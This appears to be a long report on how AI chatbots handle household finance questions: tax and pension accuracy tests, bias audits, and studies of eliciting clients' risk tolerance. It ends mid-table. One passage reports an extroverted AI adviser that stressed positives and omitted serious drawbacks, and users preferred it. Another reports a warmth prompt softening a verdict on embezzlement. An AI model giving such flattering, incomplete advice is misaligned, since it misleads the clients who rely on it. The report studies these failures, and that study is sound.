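The reviewer should then check the conclusions, since a conclusion can be wrong even when its figures are correct. One agent in Guan and colleagues' collection reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years. It called this a majority and concluded that the schedule minimised near-term pressure on the company's cash, but 56.7% fell due within five years. Our client's question about debt could easily lead to the same mistake.

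A system that checks an answer claim by claim cannot detect omissions, so they need a separate check. Before reading the answer, the reviewer can list what it must contain. For the question about debt, the list would include the total owed, the dates when large loans fall due, and the cash available to repay them.

Somebody should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, regardless of who is legally responsible for the review. Guo and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people who trust a checker stop checking for themselves. In a sample of 100 passed answers from the example above, a reviewer would expect to find about one error if the detector catches 90% of errors, and about five if it misses 46.8% of them.

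## Answering household questions about tax, pensions and debt

To check an answer about tax or pensions, a reviewer first has to work out which rule applies, whereas they can check an answer about a company against its filing. The rule depends on where the person asking lives, the tax year, their income and sometimes the type of account their money is in. People often leave out one of these facts because they don't know it matters.

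### How one missing fact changes the answer

Suppose an employee in England earns £100,000 and receives a £10,000 bonus in the 2026–27 tax year. The employee owes £6,000 of income tax on the bonus, even though the tax rate is 40%. Most people pay no income tax on their first £12,570, but this allowance shrinks by £1 for every £2 of income above £100,000. The bonus therefore makes another £5,000 of salary taxable at 40%, which adds £2,000 to the £4,000 due on the bonus itself. In Scotland, where the rate at this level is 45%, the total is £6,750. If the employee pays the whole bonus into a pension, they owe no income tax on it that year. A model can't give the right figure without the employee's salary, country and planned pension contribution.

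Chatbots often assume the user is in the United States when a question doesn't name a country. In 2026 Which?, a British consumer group, asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 money questions. When it asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the chatbots' answer could fail to declare a condition.

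Outdated information causes similar errors. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that the UK had replaced in October 2024. For a higher-rate taxpayer who sells shares, the rate rose from 20% to 24%, so the old rate understates the tax on a £10,000 taxable gain by £400. ChatGPT sent a user looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Raconteur describes another test in which Claude wrongly stated that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, which had ordered it to stop regulated activities in the UK in 2021.

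Users can also get a rule wrong in their question. In a September 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free British savings or investment account, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to pay in too much.

### A procedure in four steps

A person or an agent can avoid many of these errors by working in a fixed order:

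1. Establish the place, the date and the personal facts that the rule depends on. If one is missing, ask for it or give a separate answer for each case.
2. Fetch the current rule from the body that makes or administers it, such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States or HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) in Britain. Note which tax year it covers and whether the government has announced a change.
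3. Calculate with a tool, and show the inputs.
4. State the exceptions that could reverse the answer.

Chatbots sometimes ask for the financial details an answer depends on. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only for salary.

They are less reliable at the second. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread on reducing council tax, a local property tax. In the 2025 test, when asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed companies that charge for the service next to the government's free one. OpenAI told Which? that its own runs with search switched on gave different results from those in the 2026 test. Search probably helps with rules that change, but a forum link is weak support for a tax rule.

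The client's question about shares is partly about tax. It is set in the United States in late 2026, but the client has not given their income, their state or the type of account that holds the $60,000. For a first answer, we can assume a federal tax rate of 24% on extra income, no state income tax, and an ordinary savings account paying 4%.

The IRS does not allow a deduction for interest on a card used for personal spending, so the debt costs the full $1,980 a year. If the client paid it off with $9,000 of savings, they would give up $360 of interest, or about $274 after tax. They would be about $1,706 better off over the year, with no investment risk.

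Shares bought with that $9,000 would have to do better than the card costs, after tax:

required return = card rate / (1 − tax rate on the gain)

Most people pay 15% federal tax on gains from shares held for more than a year, so the required return is 22% / 0.85, or 25.9% a year. For shares sold sooner, the client's 24% rate applies and the required return is 28.9%, and very few investors could count on earning either.

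If the $60,000 is in a traditional retirement account, paying the debt down from wages would probably be better. A 34-year-old usually owes income tax on a withdrawal plus an additional 10%. At a combined 34%, the client would have to withdraw about $13,636 to have $9,000 left, and the $4,636 paid to the IRS is more than two years of card interest. The calculation also changes if the card has a temporary 0% rate. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar the client puts into a retirement plan, the client should usually keep making those contributions while paying off the card.

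Following these steps settles what to do about the debt but not whether to buy the shares, because a client with the money in a savings account could pay off the card and still have $51,000 left.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

Researchers at the University of Illinois began testing ChatGPT's advice on household finances when it ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it 21 scenarios on topics such as mortgages, medical bills, debt consolidation and gambling winnings, and Sterling Raskie, a certified financial planner, assessed the replies. The model made basic arithmetic mistakes and was bad at prioritizing the steps, which is the main thing someone with card debt and spare cash needs help with.

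Schlosky and Raskie, in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-4.0. According to Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), the newer version made fewer mathematical errors and organized its answers somewhat better, but it still left out the tax on lottery winnings. In one scenario, a salesman had secretly added 0.25% to invoices for 25 years and kept $5 million. ChatGPT-3.5 had clearly described this as illegal, whereas ChatGPT-4.0 wrote only that it "could be considered embezzlement".

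The newer model may not have caused the change, because Schlosky and Raskie also changed the prompt. Their new prompt told ChatGPT that its clients praised it for being empathetic and friendly, among other virtues. Schlosky and Raskie suspect that this softened the tone without improving the recommendations, so a firm that tells a chatbot to sound warm should check that it still gives unwelcome answers plainly. A shorter trial of version 5.0 found fewer arithmetic mistakes but still inadequate advice. All these models are now old, and one planner made the judgements, so the study is mainly useful as a record of which problems diminished first.

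### Saturn's test of 18 models

The largest recent test is *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings, repeating each question five times, and assessed more than 10,000 answers. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

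*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports the main results, which leave out one retired model.

| | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 43% |
| Easiest questions | 54% |
| Hard questions | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | 61% |
| Best model on hard questions | 33% |

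The hard questions were multi-part scenarios with precise figures and interacting tax rules, much like the bonus example. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99% of these questions. Newer models have come out since the test, so the best scores are probably out of date.

Paid models failed less often than free ones, by an average of 14 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst free models was almost twice as large, so choosing a good free model helped at least as much as paying. ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max) failed 56% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%. Part of the gap between free and paid models may reflect age and size, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and newer models generally did better. Still, people who cannot afford an adviser are the most likely to rely on a free model,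 so they tend to get the weaker answers.

Most of the failures that Randall gives a cause for were omissions. The last column below shows each share multiplied by the 57% failure rate, assuming Saturn put each failed answer in only one category.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
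| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other errors | 36.1% | 20.6% |

By this estimate, about 32% of all answers failed because they left something out, and about 25% failed for another reason. The headline that chatbots are wrong 57% of the time therefore overstates how often they told people something false, although 25% is still a high rate for questions about tax and pensions.

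Invented rules were rare, appearing in 3.5% of answers, but they can be expensive. If the errors were independent, a household that asked 20 questions would have about an even chance of meeting at least one. Shibli (2026) reports in *غالبية الاستشارات المالية عبر الذكاء الاصطناعي «خاطئة»* that Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a rule that graduates may stop repaying a student loan if they move abroad. In another answer, the same model made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver £17,500.

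The low share of outdated rules is a little surprising given the Which? examples. Saturn's categories may explain it. Shibli reports that some models ignored planned tax changes, and Saturn could have counted those answers as incomplete rather than outdated.

### Whether all-pass scoring is fair to a chat answer

Errors compound across required points as they do across the steps of a calculation. A model that is 85% accurate on each independent point would pass 44% of questions with five required points and 12% of questions with thirteen. These rates are close to Saturn's average score and its score on hard questions, respectively. The models may therefore have handled each point in a hard question about as well as each point in an ordinary one, and failed more often because hard questions had more points.

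The standard also assesses the first reply as if it were all the advice. In a real conversation, the user can ask follow-up questions, such as what happens if they miss the deadline, and a good adviser would not put every exception into the first answer. Someone also has to decide which points are required, which depends on the user's circumstances. Omitting the tax on early retirement withdrawals would be dangerous if our client's savings were in a retirement account, but harmless if they were in a bank.

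People can't ask about a rule they have never heard of. Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* cites an Experian survey in which 96% of those who had asked AI for help with money called the experience positive. But Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell told Shibli that advisers sometimes get in touch because they want to undo strange decisions that clients have made on a chatbot's suggestion before it is too late.

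All-pass scoring is reasonable for an answer that someone will act on at once, such as how much to withdraw from a pension this year, but too strict for a first explanation of how pensions work. Saturn's easiest questions seem closer to requests for such an explanation, since they covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. A fairer report would give separate rates for false statements, omissions that could cost the user money, and minor omissions. Vals AI's benchmark partly does this with its dealbreakers.

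Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. Its customers are more than 750 advice firms, and *The State of AI in Advice* describes its aim as expanding access to "high-quality, human led advice", so evidence that consumers should not rely on chatbots alone supports its business. Saturn also chose the questions and the required points, and small choices there can change an all-pass score a lot. None of this makes the scores wrong, but independent experts could regrade a sample of the answers. Scores for human advisers answering the same questions in one written reply would also help.

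### Why Which? reports higher scores

Scores in the 2026 Which? test run from 60% to 68%, well above Saturn's average, although Which? tested only free tools. They are probably higher mainly because Which? marked each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities and added up the marks.

| Tool | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
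| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 47% | 60% |

The other three qualities were honesty, usefulness and clarity. Accuracy counts for a fifth of the total, so an answer with no marks for accuracy could in principle score 80%. An answer that was correct except for one missing deadline might get 90% from Which? and fail Saturn's test. For decisions about tax, the accuracy score is more useful than the total.

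The questions were also easier. Which? chose common ones from search trends, and the tools did best on how much the state pension is worth, how equity release works (a way for older homeowners to raise money from their home) and tips for paying off debt. Chatbots therefore handle a client's question about card debt fairly well. The tools did worse on questions whose answers change from week to week. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three failed to find the best ones.

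Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, which is a fair criticism of the ranking. Two answers that each scored 60 points lower would produce the eight-point gap between first and last place. Perplexity fell from first in the 2025 test, with 71%, to joint last in 2026, but the earlier test had 40 questions that also covered law, health and travel, so the fall is weak evidence that the tool got worse. The individual errors are better evidence than the ranking because anyone can check them against the rules. Which? sells its own money guidance for £49 a year, so it competes with free chatbots.

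### When tools disagree

In June 2026, Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude of the University of Georgia published a study of chatbots' consistency rather than their accuracy, described in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026). They gave seven chatbots three invented cases and changed only the person's race and gender. In one case, a 30-year-old with a $100,000 income, an unemployed spouse, two children and no mortgage asked how much to keep for emergencies. In another, the same kind of household had $300,000 to invest and a low tolerance for risk. In the third, a 67-year-old retiree asked how much to withdraw from savings each year.

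Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500 in every version of the first case, about $10,000 more than the other tools' average. Neither amount is clearly wrong, since planners commonly suggest three to six months of spending. If the family spends $6,250 a month, $37,500 covers six months and $27,500 covers a little over four. When two tools disagree about a tax rate, at least one is wrong, but their recommendations for a cash reserve may differ and still both fall within the accepted range.

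All seven tools recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement, or $40,000 in the first year from savings of $1 million. This matches traditional advice, and a 67-year-old could reasonably start from it. But the tools may all have learned the 4% figure because it is so widely repeated. It is based on US market history and a retirement of about 30 years, so their agreement doesn't make it right for someone who retires at 50.

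The differences by race and gender are harder to defend. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. In the investment case, Meta AI suggested fewer stocks for women, and DeepSeek told African Americans to hold no cash. Some of these differences may be chance, and they mean little unless they are larger than the differences between repeated runs.

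Chatterjee suggested a model may assume that a man from a minority would take longer to find a new job and so need more cash. A longer time out of work is a good reason to hold a larger reserve, but race is a poor way to estimate how long one person would be out of work. A chatbot could instead ask how secure the person's job is, how long their last job search took, and whether anyone else in the household could earn.

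## Finding out a client's circumstances and attitude to risk

A chatbot can get the personal facts it needs by asking the client, reading the client's bank and card accounts, or using what it has stored from earlier conversations. The client's attitude to risk is the hardest fact to establish, because many people answer the same question about it differently a few months later.

### Asking, reading accounts and remembering

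Asking is the best way to learn about plans and feelings. No bank record shows whether our 34-year-old client hopes to buy a home next year, expects to keep their job, or would panic if the shares halved in value. Asking also lets the client choose what to disclose. However, people often misremember their balances.

Connected accounts supply exact figures. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, free and paying users in the United States can link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and can separately link a credit report from the credit bureau Experian. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes a similar feature for paying US subscribers, which began as a trial in November and covers up to two years of transactions. Anthropic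 did not design it to give investment advice, so our client could use it to plan the card repayment but should not expect it to answer the question about shares.

Google (2026) lets all US users of its Gemini app connect Google Wallet, so that answers reflect their spending. Sood (2026), in *Gemini can now dig into your Google Wallet to analyze your spending*, reports that Gemini also reads transactions through Plaid, and that the Wallet link also gives it access to boarding passes, event tickets and loyalty cards. None of these three products can move a client's money. The search company Perplexity also lets users link their accounts. McGuirk (2026), in *Plaid and Perplexity expand integration to power personalized financial insights*, reports that the two companies extended these links in April from investment accounts to other kinds of account.

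Even when a client links an account, the most important fact can be missing. OpenAI warns that some banks share balances but not interest rates or due dates, so ChatGPT might have our client's $9,000 card balance without the 22% rate. If the data include a month's interest charge of $165, it can estimate the annual rate as 165 × 12 / 9,000, or 22%. Otherwise it has to get the rate from the client. Spending totals can also be wrong, because the software may count paying the card bill as spending. A client who buys $400 of groceries on a card and then pays the bill could appear to have spent $800.

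Stored memories can fill some of these gaps. ChatGPT keeps what OpenAI calls financial memories, such as a loan from the user's parents or an agreement to split the rent with a partner. A bank record might show the full rent payment but not the partner's share. But memories go out of date. If our client mentioned a secure job last year and has since lost it, advice that relies on the old remark could be worse than advice from a chatbot that has no stored memories and asks. Chatbots could reduce this risk by storing a date with each memory and confirming the important ones before using them.

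| Way of learning | Good for | Tends to miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Plans, job security, attitude to risk | Exact balances, and facts the client doesn't think to mention | What the client types |
| Reading accounts | Balances, spending, debts | Plans, unlinked accounts, sometimes interest rates | A detailed record of purchases |
| Remembering | Earlier goals and private arrangements | Anything that has changed since | A record that grows with each conversation |

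Two years of card transactions can reveal an illness, a religious donation or a separation, none of which a chatbot needs to know to recommend paying off a credit card. Anthropic does not train its models on conversations in the finance section of its app, while whether OpenAI trains on such conversations in ChatGPT depends on the user's general training setting.

When a client disconnects a financial account from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but past conversations and financial memories remain until the client deletes them separately. A client who wants less information kept can use a temporary chat, in which ChatGPT does not open linked accounts or save memories.

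With Plaid, clients at least don't have to give a chatbot their bank password, because they sign in to the bank themselves. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Bank of America has warned customers against sharing their passwords with AI assistants. For a single question like our client's, typing in the savings, debt, interest rate and monthly spending would be nearly as useful as linking accounts, and would reveal far less. Linking is more useful for someone who wants continuing help with a budget.

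### Willingness to take risk and ability to bear a loss

Risk tolerance is how much risk a client is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss the client's finances can bear. Account data is good evidence of capacity. Suppose our client has $51,000 left after paying off the card, spends $4,000 a month, and puts $20,000 into the shares. If the shares lose half their value, the client still has $41,000, or about ten months of spending. Most people with a steady job could absorb that loss. But if the client needs $50,000 for a house deposit in the spring, the same loss would stop the purchase.

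Neither calculation shows how the client would feel about losing $10,000, so information about their risk tolerance has to come mainly from them. Their existing investments are weak evidence of that tolerance, because many people leave a portfolio alone for years, whether or not it still suits them.

### A test of conversational advisers

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested how well a model could find out what investors wanted by talking to them. They recruited 64 people through a university and kept valid data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in 150 to 200 words. One investor wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, another wanted steady dividends, and the third took risks on undervalued companies. Each description implied three preferences without listing them.

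The model, Llama-3.1 8B, asked questions until it had covered the topics on its list, which typically took about five minutes. A summary of the replies became the investor's profile. The participant then discussed four companies with the model, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest. A financial expert had already scored how well each company fitted each investor.

Because the participants were acting, the researchers knew the right answers, which they could not have known with real clients. But the participants had no money at stake, so the study tests whether a model can identify preferences in conversation, not whether people know their own preferences.

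| Investor | Preferences identified by a human expert | Preferences identified by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 78% | 78% |
| Steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The human expert spoke to only three participants for each investor, or nine preferences, so the expert's scores of 78% and 89% differ by only one preference. The model's score for the risk-taking investor is too low to explain that way.

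Some of those failures began when participants confused growth shares with undervalued ones, or cyclical companies (whose sales rise and fall with the economy) with steadier ones. In others, the model recorded a preference that the participant had not expressed, especially when the participant was unsure or contradicted themselves. One contradiction was asking for non-cyclical shares while choosing companies that sell non-essential goods, for which demand is cyclical. A good adviser would have pointed this out and asked which preference mattered more.

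### What happened when the model misunderstood

Takayanagi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the four companies with the expert's, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two positions. With four companies and no ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. Swapping the top two companies gives 0.8, reversing the whole list gives −1, and random rankings give zero on average.

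| Adviser | Average correlation with the expert |
|---|---|
| Did not know the investor's preferences | 0.110 |
| Used the profile from the conversation | 0.310 |
| The same, when the model got most preferences right | 0.481 |
| The same, when it did not | −0.228 |

An accurate profile therefore helped a good deal. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a wrong one steered participants towards unsuitable companies. That is plausible, but the averages imply that only seven or eight participants were in the group with wrong profiles. Their own confusion could also explain the result, since someone who mixes up growth and value shares will both mislead the adviser and rank the companies badly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a model a wrong profile of an investor who had explained their preferences correctly.

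Participants did not notice much difference in quality between the two advisers. On a seven-point scale for understanding their needs, they rated the adviser that knew their preferences 5.7 and the one that didn't 5.8. Of the seven qualities they rated, only the financial information provided differed by more than chance would explain. So a client's satisfaction is poor evidence that the adviser has understood them. Before giving any advice, a firm could show the client their profile in plain words and let them correct it, though the study did not test this.

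### Why users preferred the worse adviser

Thirty-one of the participants used two advisers, both of which had a profile of the participant drawn from the conversation. Takayanagi and colleagues told one model to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious but the opposite on those three traits. Participants' rankings were closer to the expert's after talking to the conscientious adviser, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.122 for the extroverted one. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, rating it 5.5 compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one. Participants whose preferences both advisers had captured also felt more comfortable relying on the extroverted one.

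The wording of the advice probably explains much of this. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, focused on a company's strengths and left out serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain language and gave a more balanced account. Seven participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. A share's prospects are often uncertain, so users may have rated the better adviser lower for saying so.

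The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on preference. Takayanagi and colleagues report no statistical test of the gap between 0.26 and 0.122, and the two personalities differed in several traits at once, so extroversion alone may not be the cause. The model was also small and is now old. A newer one would very likely identify preferences better, but clients would be no better at judging its advice. A firm that chooses between two versions of a chatbot by asking users which they like could therefore pick the one that gives worse advice.

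### How often people change their answer

A model can record every reply correctly and still get a misleading picture of a client's attitude to risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) began with the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US government survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, people chose one of four statements, ranging from being unwilling to take any financial risk to taking substantial risks in the hope of substantial returns.

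Among 3,712 households in which the same person answered twice, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely moved, so there was no general shift towards caution.

In a second dataset, from the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, no crisis occurred between the two measurements. 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again about six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by two points or more.

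### What a changed answer does to the advice

Bakshi and colleagues then gave seven models the profiles of 800 households from the US survey, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each profile listed age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and the answer to the risk question. The models returned the percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. Every model received each profile once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts unchanged.

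The recommended stock share moved by an average of 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the steadiest model, and 16.3 for Mistral Large 4, the least steady. These averages include households that gave the same answer twice. Among households whose answer changed, the average move was 24 to 35 points, depending on the model. Sending an identical profile twice changed the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' replies explains little of the effect.

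The result held up well under other tests. Rewording the request changed a model's average swing by at most 2.5 points, even when the new wording included an instruction to act in the client's best interest. The Basel–Berlin answers produced swings of 11 to 18 points. Other audits have also found that models rely more on stated risk tolerance than on any other fact about a client.

Younger clients got the least stable advice. The average swing was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and each change also moved the models' advice further, because the models limit the amount of stocks they recommend to older clients whatever their answers. Poorer households had larger swings too, but most of that difference disappeared after Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education.

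For households under 40 whose answer changed, the advice moved by 38 percentage points on average. On our client's $60,000, that is about $23,000, more than the $20,000 purchase the client is asking about. A client who uses the chatbot only once would not know that a different answer on another day could have moved that much money.

### How much the advice should move

Some movement is right, because the answer contains real information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat the answer x as the client's true attitude t plus noise e, the part due to mood, wording or a slip. If someone answers twice and only the noise differs, the correlation between the answers equals the reliability ρ, the share of the variation in answers that comes from attitude:

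ρ = var(t) / var(x) = 0.47

The other 53% is noise. The facts in the profile, such as age and income, predict 21% of the variation in answers. By assumption, they cannot predict noise, so all of that 21% is variation in attitude.

Set the total variation in answers to 1 and remove the part that the facts predict. What remains is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, of which 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 is attitude. The share of the remaining variation that reflects attitude is therefore

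λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

The best estimate of the client's attitude starts from m, the answer that the facts predict, and moves a third of the way towards the answer the client gave:

estimated attitude = m + 0.33 × (x − m)

For example, if the four statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk) and people like our client typically choose 2, the estimate is 2.33 when the client chooses 3. If they choose 2 the next time, it is 2.00. A one-level change in the answer therefore changes the estimate of their attitude by only a third of a level.

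Bakshi and colleagues calculated how far each model's advice would have moved if it had used this estimate instead of the raw answer. To do this, they needed to know how strongly the model responds to attitude when it has no reason to doubt the answer, so they repeated the test with a statement that people almost always give the same answer when asked again. Five of the seven models responded about as strongly without the statement as with it, which suggests that they normally treat the answer as reliable. Without the statement, Claude Haiku 5.5's response was 89% as strong as with it and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as strong, whereas the formula gives 33%. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

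This conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the facts in the profile.
- The recommended stock share rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between repeated answers measures reliability.
- A model that has been told the answer is very reliable responds to it without any discount of its own.

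The fourth assumption is the easiest to doubt because it treats any real change of mind between 2007 and 2009 as noise. If some changes were real, reliability is higher than 0.47 and the advice should move more. Recalculating with higher values gives a smaller excess.

| Assumed reliability | Discount factor λ | Actual swing divided by justified swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (US survey) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
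| 0.57 (Basel–Berlin) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Bakshi and colleagues know of no single risk question with a reliability as high as 0.80. Even at that reliability, six models moved too much, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about the right amount. The fifth assumption could bias the result in either direction. The excess would look too large if a model kept discounting the answer despite the statement, and too small if it took the statement as a request to rely more on the answer.

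The second assumption also looks doubtful for young clients. They change their answers more often, so their answers may contain more noise, and one discount for everybody would then be too weak for them. The measured swings do not depend on any of these assumptions. I find the case that the models overreact convincing, but the evidence does not support a more precise estimate than "about twice as much as they should".

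### Three ways to steady the advice

The easiest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues told the models that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about four people in ten later choose a different statement. The warning cut the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The warning also changed how much the models recommended putting in stocks. For clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% to 22%, while for those at the two riskiest levels it fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. On $60,000, the most cautious client's recommended stock holding would rise from $2,400 to $13,200. The models gave more weight to age, but they mostly moved everyone's recommendation towards a generic middle portfolio. The formula would instead move each recommendation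 towards what the client's own circumstances predict, and would change the average by only about 2 points.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the effect of asking more questions by adding answers from the people in the Basel–Berlin study about how likely each was to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models, but the advice to different people also became more alike. For most models, the advice was therefore not clearly steadier relative to the differences between clients. The added answers also lowered the recommended stock share by 6 to 12 points.

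Those three questions are about particular investments, so they are not repeated measurements of one attitude. A set of questions that all measured the same thing could do better. If k such questions each have reliability ρ, their average has reliability

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Three questions at 0.47 would reach 1.41 / 1.94, or 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues did not test such a set with the models.

The third remedy is to ask the client about the discrepancy. For 200 households, the researchers showed the models the 2007 answer as the client's previous one and created three cases. In the first, the client gives the same answer today. In the second, the client picks the wrong statement, so today's answer is one level away. In the third, the client has changed their mind. The adviser asks which statement fits now and, if it differs from the earlier one, whether the reason is a deliberate change,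 a misunderstanding or uncertainty. A scripted reply then resolves the question.

A good method should ignore the mistake but respond to the deliberate change. The table shows how many percentage points the recommended stock share moved, on average, across the seven models.

| Method | After a mistaken answer | After a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Add the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
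| Ask the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The 33.5-point figure is much higher than the 10 to 16 points in the main test because every client's answer changed here. The warning reduced both the wanted and unwanted movements by about half, since it gives the model no way to tell a mistake from a change of mind. The question nearly eliminated the unwanted movement and kept all of the wanted movement. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit comes from the information rather than the conversation.

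The scripted clients made this easy by stating plainly which answer was right, so the models mostly had to follow an explicit correction. The question includes uncertainty as a possible reason, but no client in the three cases gives it, though "I'm not sure" may be the most common honest reply. Real replies can also be less clear than a script, as when some participants in the study by Takayanagi and colleagues confused growth and value shares. A new client also has no earlier answer to compare, so the adviser could rephrase the question later in the conversation and ask about any difference.

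A firm can run the main test on its own system cheaply. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on model fees for the audit and its checks, and $64 on the clarification test. They recommend using pairs of answers from the firm's own returning clients. The usual method of inventing varied clients and checking that their advice differs would not reveal the problem, because a model that overreacts to the risk answer does well on that check.

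### When steadier advice overrides the client

Discounting an answer means replacing part of what a client said with what similar people tend to say. This improves estimates on average but can be wrong for an individual client. If a client sincerely chooses 1, no risk, while people of the same age and income typically choose 2, the formula gives 1.67, two-thirds of the way from the client's answer to the typical one. So even the careful version of the discount overrides a sincerely cautious client, though less crudely than the warning that moved such clients from 4% to 22% in stocks.

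Discounting a client's answer corrects an error if the client ticked the wrong box. A single answer isn't enough to tell whether that happened, so Bakshi and colleagues prefer remedies that gather more information from the client. They advise firms that do discount answers to use separate software, where staff can check the calculation and explain it to the client, rather than a line in the prompt.

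A client's capacity for loss is a better reason than statistics for departing from what they want, but it should only be used to lower the risk, not raise it. If a client needs the money in the spring, they can't afford a large loss, however willing they are to risk one, so the adviser should recommend less risk than they asked for. A client who could afford the loss is still entitled to refuse the risk. The adviser can explain what caution may cost over thirty years and ask again, but should then accept the answer.

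Our client's request is some evidence of their attitude to risk, since few very cautious people would put a third of their savings into one company. If the client also chooses "not willing to take any financial risks", the chatbot should not recommend a moderate portfolio as a compromise, because the client may think shares in a familiar company are safe, or may have read the statement as referring to gambling. It would be more useful to ask, "If the $20,000 fell to $10,000 next year, what would you do?"

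## Turning a client's circumstances into a portfolio

A model has to use a client's age, savings, debts, plans and attitude to risk to recommend how much money to put in each investment. Two competent advisers could reasonably suggest 50% and 70% in stocks for the same person, because they expect different returns or differ in how much they worry about a crash. A tester therefore can't mark a portfolio against an answer key, the way Vals AI marks a revenue figure. The tester can still check whether the advice changes when the client's circumstances do.

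### Changing one fact at a time

The tester writes a client profile, asks the model for a recommendation, then changes one fact and asks again. The share in stocks should fall, whatever it was before, if the client will need the money in two years instead of thirty, but it should stay the same if only the client's ethnicity changes. The tester runs each version several times and counts only changes larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

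*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented clients, five times each. Each time, the model chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of clients got the same portfolio all five times.

One of the study's examples is a single 45-year-old who earns $300,000, has a moderate risk tolerance and is saving for retirement in 30 years. The table shows the estimated probability that each model would recommend the riskiest portfolio.

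| | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
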